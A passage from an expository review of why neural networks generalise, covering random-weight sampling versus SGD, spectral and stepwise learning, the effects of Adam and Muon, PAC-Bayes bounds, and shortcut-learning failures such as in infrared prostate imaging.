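With true labels, a few tens of functions account for 90% of the outcomes of both methods, and the two probabilities of a function usually agree to within a factor of ten. Both methods also find very unusual functions, since only about one in $10^{25}$ of the possible answer sheets has three mistakes or fewer. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, for a recurrent network (one that reads text word by word) on film reviews, and with several other optimisers. They conclude that the parameter-function map, rather than some special property of SGD, is the main reason why networks generalise.

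With 20% random labels, the agreement largely breaks down. SGD still finds nearly everything that sampling finds, but three quarters of its outcomes are functions that sampling never found, and its error is more than twice as high. Mingard and colleagues' explanation is that the functions that fit noisy labels have more nearly equal probabilities. The details of the search then matter, because no function has a region of weight space so much larger than the others that almost any search would find it.

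Those details matter somewhat with true labels too. With cross-entropy loss and Adam, a common variant of SGD, test error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair when explaining why the error isn't 50%. But practitioners care mostly about differences of this size, such as a factor of two in the error rate.

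The comparison also has a free parameter, the assumed scale of the random weights. In an earlier test on seven-bit functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues found close agreement at a scale of 10 and much worse at a scale of 1. The spread of the weights they measured after SGD training was about a tenth of what they had assumed, and using the measured value in their theory gave much worse predictions. They took this as a possible sign that SGD adds a useful bias of its own.

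### Guess-and-check

A more direct test is to drop gradient descent and draw random weights until they fit the data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, first confirmed on a toy problem that networks can fit the training data and still generalize badly. They fitted small networks to 11 training examples while "poisoning" the loss so that the networks would fail on five test examples. Ordinary SGD did not find such solutions.

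*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* includes experiments with optimisers that never compute a gradient. One of them, guess-and-check, generates uniformly random weights until a network reaches perfect training accuracy. The networks it found also generalised, and Chiang and colleagues conclude that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* supports this with a larger network, VGG13, trained by 11 gradient-based methods and two others. All 13 methods produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model, though some did better than others.

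Guess-and-check is only practical for very small training sets. For a convolutional network and 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, an error bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues computed implies that roughly one random draw in $10^{600}$ would fit all the labels. That is far higher than the average for arbitrary labels, which is one in $10^{3010}$, but still too low for anyone to test directly whether guess-and-check would work on training sets of the size people use.

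*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* therefore approaches the question with proofs. It uses matrix factorisation to study what it calls the "volume hypothesis", the claim that networks would still generalise under guess-and-check. The model is a product of several matrices, called factors, fitted to partial information about a target matrix, such as some of its entries. It generalises if it gets the rest right. The paper proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the factors get wider, becoming inferior to gradient descent, but better as the number of factors grows.

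One can see why in the simplest case, a product of random matrices. With two matrices, each entry of the product is a sum with one term per unit of width. When the matrices are wide, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fixing some of them to match the data gives no information about the others. But a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest, so it is close to rank 1. Its entries are then strongly related, which helps predict the others if the target also has low rank.

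This result doesn't contradict the MNIST results, even though those rely on very wide networks. A wide random network still gives similar outputs for two similar images, so the training labels carry information about the test labels. In matrix completion the inputs have no such similarity, and generalization depends entirely on whether random weights produce low-rank matrices. But the matrix completion result does refute the volume hypothesis as a general law, and *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* suggests that there may be no simple answer even in simple settings.

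### Networks with a weaker bias, or the opposite one

If the bias towards simple functions is what makes networks generalise, then weakening it should make them generalise worse. Earlier experiments couldn't test this, because the bias of ReLU networks barely changes with the scale of the weights. (Without constant terms, doubling every weight in a ReLU network doesn't change the sign of its output, so the Boolean function stays the same.)

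Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, got around this by using tanh, an activation that is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at $-1$ and $1$ for large ones. When the weights of a deep tanh network are large enough, the network is in what physicists call the chaotic regime, where small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are nearly unrelated. Mingard and colleagues drew the weights of a ten-layer network from Gaussians with standard deviations from 1 to 8, in units that account for the width of the layers, and found that the bias towards simple functions of seven bits got weaker as the weights got larger.

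Even at 8, the bias was still huge by ordinary standards. The simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. What matters, though, is how this compares with the number of complex functions. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, the chance that a random network has complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) \propto 2^K \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}$$

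If $a=1$, the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are equally likely. If $a=0.8$, a function 100 bits more complex is about $10^{24}$ times less likely, but its level of complexity is about a million times more likely, because that level contains so many more functions. Mingard and colleagues found that $P(K)$ was nearly flat when the weights had a standard deviation of 1, and heavily tilted towards complex functions when it was 8.

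This carried over to networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested on the other 64. The network with small weights did much better on simple target functions, but both networks did badly on very complex ones. In one comparison with 100 training inputs and 10,000 solutions per network, the LZ scores of the learned functions were never much above 70 for the network with small weights, and never much below 70 for the one with large weights.

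The same change in weight scale also affects training, since large starting weights tend to make it lazy. But there is good reason to think that the damage comes mainly from the prior, meaning the probabilities $P(f)$ before training, and not from the training dynamics. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same study, multiplies $P(K)$ by the chance that a function of complexity $K$ fits $m$ training examples, which is about $(1-\epsilon)^m$ if the function is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs. For $\epsilon$ it uses the five best functions at each level of complexity. The result matched the main features of what SGD found, for both weight scales and for several targets and training set sizes, although the calculation includes nothing about SGD.

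The evidence is less direct for image data, because the networks were too big for the same calculation. The preprint reports that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, fully connected tanh networks generalised worse with larger weights and with more layers, and that random draws from the larger-weight networks gave more complex functions. The effect of depth depends on the activation function. In the ReLU networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues, going from two hidden layers to five and then eight shifted random functions towards lower complexity.

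Teney and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their random networks in *Neural Redshift*. According to the summary in Paren's *Sometimes less is more* (2026), simplicity bias depends on a network's components and is not a property of neural networks in general. These components include the activation, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activity within a layer). In a 2025 follow-up, Teney and colleagues designed activations that bias networks towards complex functions instead.

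An activation can remove the bias toward simple functions. Suppose one neuron outputs the sign of $\cos(w_1x_1+\dots+w_7x_7)$, with weights drawn from a very wide distribution. Flipping the bit $x_i$ moves the argument of the cosine by $w_i$, which is effectively a random angle, so the output changes half the time. The average sensitivity is 3.5, the same as for a function picked at random from all $2^{128}$. People may have settled on the usual components partly because they favour simple functions, since networks without this bias would have done badly on most real data.

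### What random draws leave out

Sampling networks at random is a good way to test whether gradient descent is needed to explain generalisation. If randomly drawn networks that fit the data also generalise, gradient descent can't be a necessary part of the explanation. Gradient descent must be adding something when trained networks generalise but random ones don't, as with wide matrix factorisations. The evidence that random networks generalise comes from tiny training sets, and otherwise from Gaussian processes used in place of random draws. These processes correspond to infinitely wide networks that don't learn new features, so they can't show what feature learning contributes. Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why networks generalise at all, not how to make them generalise better.

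Random sampling also can't explain why the starting point matters. Liu and colleagues found that SGD generalised far worse from weights that had memorised random labels than from random weights, even though the architecture and training data, and therefore $P_B(f\mid S)$, were the same. The match between SGD and random sampling therefore holds for ordinary random starts, where SGD has to travel far enough for the size of each region to matter.

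$P_B(f\mid S)$ assigns probability only to functions that fit the training data, so it leaves out the functions a network computes before it fits that data. It also doesn't depend on how long training has lasted. Any regularity in the order in which networks learn things therefore has to come from the training process.

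## Gradient descent learns simple functions first

Gradient descent tends to fit the simple parts of a task before the complicated ones. Researchers can derive this order exactly for kernel regression, which describes lazy training, and for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear activations. Simon and colleagues list both among the solvable settings of deep learning theory. For kernels, "simple" usually means smooth, while for linear networks it means low-rank. Both derivations assume steps so small that training time $t$ is continuous.

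### Lazy training fits smooth functions first

Let $r_i = f(x_i;\theta)-y_i$ be the network's error on training example $i$, and let the loss be $\frac12\sum_i r_i^2$. Gradient descent then moves the weights at the rate $d\theta/dt = -\sum_j r_j\nabla f(x_j)$, and by the chain rule the errors change at the rate

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\sum_j K_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$$

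The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry $K_{ij}$ measures how much a step that corrects the output at $x_j$ also shifts the output at $x_i$. In lazy training the gradients hardly change, so $K$ is constant. Each eigenvector of $K$ is then a pattern of errors across the training set that shrinks without changing shape. If $c_i$ is the amount of the $i$-th pattern in the error and $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue,

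$$c_i(t) = c_i(0)\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

A pattern with eigenvalue 10 falls to 1% of its starting size by $t\approx0.46$, and a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 takes until $t\approx46$.

To see which patterns have large eigenvalues, suppose the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle and $K_{ij}$ depends only on the angle between two inputs, with large values for close neighbours. The eigenvectors are then waves around the circle. Multiplying a wave by $K$ replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values nearby. A slow wave hardly varies among neighbours, so it keeps most of its size, but the peaks and troughs of a fast wave cancel. If the kernel is a Gaussian with a width of 0.5 radians, a wave with $k$ cycles has an eigenvalue proportional to $e^{-k^2/8}$. Training therefore takes about 20 times as long to fit five cycles as to fit one, and about 240,000 times as long to fit ten. The tangent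 kernels of ReLU networks have a corner at zero angle, which typically makes the eigenvalues on a circle fall only about as fast as $1/k^2$. Slow waves are still fitted first, but ten cycles take only about 100 times as long as one.

This also suggests why random labels take longer to fit than true ones. Random labels contain every pattern in roughly equal amounts, including those with tiny eigenvalues.

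Both experiments and theory support this spectral bias in networks outside the lazy regime. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) cites several papers that found that networks learn low frequencies first, including *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman et al., 2019).

### Linear networks learn one mode at a time

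A two-layer linear network computes $\hat y = VUx$, where $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices. The output is linear in the input, but training is nonlinear because the weights multiply each other. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) sets out the standard derivation.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the task splits into separate modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its strength $\sigma$ measures how closely the two go together in the training data. A single mode behaves like a network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the loss $\frac12(uv-\sigma)^2$. Gradient descent gives

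$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(\sigma-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(\sigma-uv)$$

If $u$ and $v$ start equal, they stay equal. The strength that the network has learned so far is $s=uv$, and it grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = (u^2+v^2)(\sigma-s) = 2s(\sigma-s)$$

The factor $\sigma-s$ is the remaining error, which also drives lazy training. The factor $s$ is new. A mode grows in proportion to its own size, so if it starts near zero it stays there for a long time. With starting size $s_0$, the solution is

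$$s(t) = \frac{\sigma}{1+\left(\frac{\sigma}{s_0}-1\right)e^{-2\sigma t}}$$

and the mode reaches half its final strength at $t=\ln(\sigma/s_0-1)/(2\sigma)$. From $s_0=0.001$, a mode of strength 4 gets there at $t\approx1.04$ and a mode of strength 1 at $t\approx3.45$. At $t=1.5$ the strong mode is at 98% of its final strength and the weak one at 2%. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each drop.

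Smaller starting weights make the steps more distinct. With $s_0=10^{-6}$, the two halfway points move to 1.90 and 6.91, but each mode takes as long as before to grow from 10% to 90% of its strength. Stepwise learning is thus a feature of rich training from small weights. In lazy training, the error in every mode shrinks from the start.

On each plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Each escape from a saddle adds a mode and raises the rank of $VU$ by one, or by more if several modes have equal strength. The derivation assumes that the starting weights line up with the modes. Dragutinović and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that small random weights line up early in training.

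Nonlinear networks can learn in similar steps. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that SGD moves from saddle to saddle when the target depends on only a few of the $d$ input variables. They also conjecture that training time grows as a power of $d$ set by the target's "leap", which is roughly the largest number of new variables the network has to discover at once. The function $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 1 because each term adds one new variable. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has leap 3 because there are no smaller terms from which the network could learn some of the variables first. They prove this for two-layer networks learning a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs.

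### Early predictions match a linear classifier

Real networks don't split neatly into modes, so experimenters need another way to tell whether early learning is simple. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. Let $F$ be the network's answer, $L$ the linear classifier's answer and $Y$ the true label. They defined

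$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

where $I(F;Y)$ is the information, in bits, that the network's answer gives about the label, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the information it still gives to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. If $\mu/I(F;Y)$ is 1, the linear classifier accounts for everything the network has learned about the labels.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks with plain SGD and no regularisation on four two-class tasks. In one, a convolutional network had to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network had just matched the accuracy of the linear classifier, the ratio was 0.80. As a control, they replaced the linear classifier with one that was equally informative about the labels but made its mistakes at random, and the ratio was 0.31. This suggests that the network was largely getting the same images right as the linear classifier,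 as well as being about as accurate.

The comparison somewhat favors the hypothesis. Several linear classifiers do about equally well on this task, and the experimenters chose the one that best matched the network at that moment, but they did not choose the random control this way. For the other three tasks they could use the single best linear classifier, and they saw the same pattern. They also warn that the network's decision boundary need not be linear at this stage, since the two classifiers only have to agree on most of the data.

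Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network accounted for the large network's performance up to a point, which came earlier for the shallower networks. The phases were less distinct for the deeper comparison networks. The ratio for the six-layer network was 0.72, against 0.40 for a random control of the same accuracy.

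### Means and covariances before finer detail

Refinetti and colleagues asked which statistics of the images a network uses at each stage of training. They built imitations of CIFAR-10 that keep some statistics and drop others. In the crudest one, each class is a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images, so its samples have the right average colours and correlations between pairs of pixels but no recognisable objects. They used image generators to make two more realistic imitations.

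They then trained a ResNet18 from the same starting weights on the real images and on each imitation, and tested every version on real CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on Gaussians was as accurate as the one trained on real images for about the first 50 steps. The match lasted about 1,000 steps with images from the weaker generator and about 2,000 with images from the better one. Four other architectures, including a transformer, gave similar results.

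Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that had already trained on ImageNet, and it learned faster but in the same order. They did this because random starting weights might have caused the order. A neuron with random weights adds up many pixels, and such sums look nearly Gaussian whatever the image contains. The pretrained network's weights were instead large and strongly correlated.

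Their smallest example shows that learning more complex statistics is different from learning a more complex function. They trained a single neuron to separate two classes of points that filled two rectangles. The neuron's boundary was a straight line throughout training, but the line changed. It first followed from the difference between the class means, then also reflected the covariances, and finally moved towards the best possible line.

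Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two networks use the same information. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, therefore reversed the design, training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited the images of one class as little as possible to give them the mean and covariance of another class. An edited aeroplane could still look like an aeroplane to a person. A network that ignored the edit would nearly always classify it as an aeroplane, so it would choose the new class far less often than the 10% expected from guessing. After about 1,000 training steps, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, chose the new class more than 40% of the time. Every other model they tested also rose well above 10%. The effect faded with further training.

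They also tested the networks on synthetic images that matched the low-order statistics of the real ones but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked earlier and lower on images that matched only the pixel averages than on images that also matched the covariances. Later in training, accuracy on these images often fell below chance. Network size made little difference.

Language models learn in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues generated some text from the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and other text from the frequencies of token pairs. They measured how well the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion weights, predicted each kind of text at different points in training. Performance peaked earlier on single-token text than on pair text, then got worse on both. Much later, the larger models improved again, apparently because they had learned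 to infer the frequencies from the text they were given.

This decline is compatible with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that networks retain the simple classifier they learn first, because a network can keep classifying the same ordinary images correctly while shifting to other features. Nakkiran and colleagues measured retention on ordinary images, whereas Belrose and colleagues used images whose simple statistics and finer details disagreed or whose finer details were missing.

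### Adam and Muon change the order

Most of the theory concerns plain gradient descent, but practitioners mostly use other optimisers. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients still take sizeable steps. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, splits the update for each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same size.

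Dragutinović and colleagues worked out what this does to the linear network above, using a version of Muon without momentum. For a single mode, $u$ and $v$ now grow at a constant rate of 1 until $uv$ reaches $\sigma$. Starting from almost zero, $u=v=t$, and therefore

$$s(t) = \min(t^2,\sigma)$$

All modes grow together, and the weakest finishes first. The mode of strength 1 finishes at $t=1$ and the mode of strength 4 at $t=2$. These times aren't comparable with those for gradient descent, because the steps have different units. There are no plateaus, because the size of the step no longer depends on the size of the gradient. A simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient has exactly the same dynamics if each mode has its own weights. Full Adam is harder to analyse, because its steps can mix the modes.

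Learning every mode at once is faster, and earlier studies found that it helps when some classes are rare. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for drawbacks. In one experiment, they trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, all representing the same four items, through a shared hidden layer. The training data included only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these 14, but only SGD's solution also worked on the other 35. The hidden layer's rank was about 4, the number of items, after SGD and much higher after the simplified Muon. Under gradient descent, a component that serves many pairings receives a larger gradient and grows faster, so the network learns a shared solution. Muon makes all the updates the same size, so these components no longer grow faster.

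They found the same problem in a small transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences went forwards by one, two or three, or backwards by one or three. After training with SGD, the network could also count backwards by two, nearly as well as forwards by two. Networks trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW (Adam with weight decay) could not. AdamW did better when it updated only a few weights at first and more as training went on. This supports the idea that gradual learning matters, although the outcome varied a lot with the learning rate.

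However, SGD's advantage in the cycle task disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers have. Each experiment also took only minutes on one graphics card. The results are good evidence that an optimiser can change which solution a network finds, but we can learn little from them about whether large language models trained with Muon generalise worse.

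The simple-first order isn't always an advantage. Earlier work, including *The Rich and the Simple* by Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), argued that SGD relies more than Adam on simple features that predict the labels only in the training data. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding a pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned to recognize the digits better than Muon or Adam did. When it was brighter, Muon did better than SGD. SGD learns the stronger feature first, so whether this order helps depends on which feature is stronger in the data.

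The evidence suggests that networks can learn means and covariances before finer statistics even when the optimiser no longer makes them learn modes one at a time. Belrose and colleagues used AdamW for their main image experiments. They also ran a check with SGD, which was meant to rule out an effect of the optimiser.

### Simple first is not the same as simple at the end

A network can learn simple functions first and still end at a complicated one, as it does when trained on random labels. Refinetti and colleagues likewise distinguish their finding from SGD's tendency to select one perfect fit among many. Conversely, guess-and-check can end at a simple function without learning functions in any order.

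The order of learning determines the result most directly when training stops early. Suppose noise in the training data adds a false mode of strength 0.1 to the linear network that started from $s_0=0.001$. That mode reaches half its strength only at $t\approx23$, long after the network has learned the modes of strength 4 and 1. A network trained only until $t=5$ has learned the real modes and almost none of the noise, but one trained to the end learns the noise too.

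The network can also stay simple if a simple function fits all the training data. Once the error reaches zero, the gradient does too, so training stops before the network learns a more complicated function. With weight decay, the weights can keep changing, which matters for grokking. The simple function may still generalise poorly if it relies on a shortcut.

For lazy training there is an exact connection between the path and the endpoint. If the network's output starts at zero, training ends at the function that fits the data with the smallest value of

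$$\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the amount of the $i$-th eigenfunction, the extension of an eigenvector to all possible inputs. Functions with small eigenvalues are therefore both slow to learn and expensive to include in the final answer. The same eigenvalues control the order of learning and the choice among perfect fits, although the chosen function can still be complicated if the labels require it.

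A network may be able to memorise noise without losing what it learned first. Nakkiran and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier with far more input coordinates than training examples. The first coordinate gives the correct label except for a fraction $p$ of examples, and each training example has a coordinate of its own, which the classifier can use to memorise it. If the starting weights aren't too large, SGD reaches 100% accuracy on the training set and $1-p$ on new data. With $p=0.1$, the classifier memorises the misleading 10% of the training examples and still gets 90% of new examples right, because new examples almost never share the coordinates it used to memorise the exceptions.

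The condition on the starting weights is essential. If the classifier starts with large weights on coordinates that the training set doesn't use, SGD never corrects them, and they can outweigh the first coordinate on new examples. Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence in networks that started from weights that had memorised random labels. An early preference for simple functions leads to a good final function only if the network doesn't start with a complicated one, and if later learning leaves the simple part intact on new data.

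## Does the preference for simple functions explain generalisation?

The usual argument from simplicity bias to generalisation has three premises:

1. Networks prefer simple functions.
2. The functions that people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense.
3. The preference is strong enough to select a simple function from the huge number that fit the training data.

The experiments with random weights and on the order of learning support the first premise, at least for standard architectures. But the preference doesn't help a network generalise if the right function is complicated, or if there are so many complicated functions that the network is still more likely to learn one of them than a simple one.

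### A bound on the test error

Suppose one gives every function $f$ a weight $P(f)$ before seeing any data, with weights that add up to at most 1. Now draw $n$ training examples independently. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function that fits all of them has

$$\text{error}(f) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{n}$$

on new examples from the same source. To see why, call the right-hand side $\epsilon_f$. A function whose true error is above $\epsilon_f$ fits all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon_f)^n \le e^{-\epsilon_f n} = \delta P(f)$. Adding this up over all functions gives at most $\delta$, so it is unlikely that even one such function fits the data.

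With $n=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$, a function with weight $2^{-20}$ that fits the data has an error of at most 1.7%. For a function with weight $2^{-1000}$ the bound is about 70%, which is almost useless, since guessing between two labels gives 50%. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of functions, so even a class that can fit any labels gets a good bound for the functions with large weights. This is how the argument avoids the problem raised by the random-label experiment.

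A large network computes any one exact function with a tiny probability, so it helps to treat many functions together, as PAC-Bayes bounds do. If we draw a function at random from all those that fit the data, in proportion to its weight, their total weight replaces $P(f)$ in the bound. For 10,000 MNIST images, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this total weight at about $10^{-600}$ for the true labels and $10^{-3010}$ for arbitrary ones, which correspond to error bounds of about 14% and 69%.

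### Wilson's case that deep learning is not so mysterious

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses such bounds to argue that the success of very flexible models was never a paradox. Wilson recommends a "soft inductive bias", which means allowing every function but preferring some to others, whereas classical theory recommends restricting what a model can express.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. It fits simple data with low-order terms and uses high-order ones only when the data require them, so it generalises on structured data and can still fit pure noise. He also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process in place of a network. The Gaussian process fits all the training labels, and its test performance gets steadily worse as the share of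 altered labels grows.

Wilson uses a version of the bound that also covers functions that make some training errors. It is looser, giving 9.2% instead of 1.7% in the example above. To apply this bound to a real network, one compresses the trained network into a file and gives the network a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$, where $C$ is the file's size in bits. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who bound the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

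This answers the claim that no known theory allows such networks to generalise, but it is less clear that it explains why they do. As Wilson notes, the weights in the bound need not be related to how the network was trained. A small file shows that training ended at a simple function, but not why it ended there or why a simple function could fit the labels. To explain both, Wilson relies on work by Goldblum and colleagues, who found that neural networks and real-world data both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. That supports the second premise in general, but the match between network and data can fail in particular cases.

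### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features predict the label and differ in simplicity. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to predict the label as well as that feature allows. In one data set with 50 coordinates, a single linear piece separates the classes along the first coordinate. The classes alternate in five bands along each of the other 49, so separating them takes four pieces. Any one coordinate is enough for perfect accuracy.

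To find out which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates across the test examples, which broke their link with the label. Shuffling the simple coordinate lowered the network's accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 others had no effect on its predictions. When they removed the simple coordinate and trained again, networks learned the banded ones well.

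They got the same result with images. Each image had an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

None of this contradicts the bound, because these networks generalise perfectly to new images from the same source. They fail only if the digits stop matching the photographs. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is more damaging. They made the simple coordinate noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates, now with seven bands, still gave 100%. Networks with one or two hidden layers relied on the noisy coordinate anyway and got 94.0% to 94.9% on the test set. A search over learning rates, batch sizes,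 momentum and weight decay didn't fix this.

These networks reached a training accuracy of between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the noisy coordinate misclassified. A boundary with six pieces would have fitted all the training data, and is surely simpler than a straight line plus a long list of exceptions. Gradient descent learned the simplest feature first and then memorised the exceptions. A preference for simple features is therefore different from a preference for the simplest function that fits the data, and the argument depends on the second.

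Paren found something similar with five weak features that each matched the label 60% of the time and one strong feature that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, transformers and fully connected networks both fitted about 99.9% of the training data. But they mostly failed to use the strong feature when it was spread over ten or more bits.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers used these artificial data sets because they had no general definition of a "feature" and needed data in which the features were easy to define. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even without an obvious shortcut. A network trained on balanced data can still do worse on one group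 than another simply because that group is more complex for the network.

### A failure in medical imaging

Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found a case in real data. They imaged slices of prostate tissue in ten infrared bands, then stained the same slices with the dye that pathologists normally use and photographed them in colour. They trained a ResNet50 on each kind of image to detect tumours. The infrared images should contain more chemical information, but test accuracy was 76.4% with infrared and 83.9% with stained tissue. (The 95% intervals are wide and just overlap.)

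The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When Oh and colleagues used another network to turn them into imitation stained images and trained on those, test accuracy rose to 83.2%. But the network trained on the original infrared images had learned almost nothing useful about shape or texture. Replacing each infrared image with its average spectrum, which removes all spatial detail, lowered test accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while doing the same to the stained images lowered it by more than 20 points.

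Oh and colleagues suggest that the infrared spectrum is too good a simple feature. It fits 82.6% of the training data by itself, which leaves little error to make the network learn anything harder. The network then fits some of the remaining cases with small variations on the spectrum that don't carry over to new patients. Stained images have no simple cue this good, so the network has to learn tissue structure. In support of this, networks trained on single infrared bands relied less on fine detail when the band was more informative. Compressing the ten bands to three didn't help, so the number of bands isn't the problem. Most standard remedies for shortcut learning added only two to four points, perhaps because many of them suppress the simple cue, which is partly right here.

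### Noisy inputs

Noise in the inputs can make the function we want to learn more complicated than the one that best fits the data. Suppose the label is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each bit then has a 25% chance of flipping before the learner sees it. Even when the learner sees 111, the original was 111 only 42% of the time. The best rule for noisy inputs is therefore to always predict 0, which is simpler than the true rule but wrong on one in eight clean inputs.

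In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with transformers and with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Transformers did well on parity, and on majority with an odd number of relevant bits. On majority, the typical transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. But these functions are special because the true rule is also the best predictor on noisy inputs. Peters and colleagues then drew 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant bits. The best predictor on noisy inputs was never more sensitive to flipped bits than the true function, and was usually much less sensitive. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data, but usually did not learn the true function.

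That alone doesn't show that simplicity bias causes the error. If a function other than the true one predicts the noisy data better, any good learner should learn it. Peters and colleagues therefore built a "trap", a task on which the true function and a much less sensitive one are about equally accurate on noisy data. Transformers learned the less sensitive function. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that penalised low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. This is good evidence that the preference itself can cause the error. However, the effect needs a lot of noise, and Peters and colleagues note that natural data may not have that much.

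### How strong the preference has to be

The random-label experiment shows that networks can fit such labels without much trouble, so the data can override their preference for simple functions. This doesn't mean the preference is too weak to explain generalisation. Nearly every function that fits random labels is complicated, and none can be expected to generalise, so the strength of the preference makes no difference to the test error in this experiment.

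A better test uses data that both a simple function and many complicated ones fit. Mingard and colleagues ran such a test with tanh networks. When the weights were large, the networks learned complicated functions, because these far outnumber simple ones, and generalised badly.

Parity is another example. Paren trained networks on the parity of half of the input bits, and the networks had to learn which half. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible inputs. Both transformers and fully connected networks learned the function perfectly from 8,000 of them, although they could have memorised those 8,000 labels and answered at random on the other inputs. Paren interprets this as a case where simplicity bias helps.

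With 18 bits and only 2,400 examples, however, the transformer got 99.3% on the training data and 53.7% on the test data. There are 48,620 ways to choose nine bits out of 18, so specifying the right parity function takes about 16 bits. By the bound, a learner that gave all of these functions equal weight and ruled out everything else would have an error of at most 0.6%. The transformer memorised thousands of labels instead, so it doesn't prefer short descriptions in the ordinary sense. Part of the reason may be that finding only some of the right bits doesn't improve predictions of parity, which makes the function hard for gradient descent to find. With 80,000 examples and proportionally longer training, the transformer learned the function perfectly.

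(With the number of steps fixed at 10,000, more data helped only up to a point. Test accuracy rose to 75.7% with 8,000 examples, but with 80,000 the transformer couldn't even fit its training set.)

### When a network drops a shortcut

Marty and colleagues offer a theory, based on their two-part code, of how the choice between features depends on the amount of data. A network should switch from a simple feature to a more complex one when the training set reaches the size

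$$N = \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the complex model}}{\text{bits saved per example}}$$

Using this requires knowing how many bits it takes to describe a model. Marty and colleagues estimate this from how quickly the network learns. They train it on a growing number of examples and record how well it predicts the next ones. The estimate is the total number of extra bits its predictions require before it reaches its final performance. In this sense, a simple model is one the network can learn from few examples.

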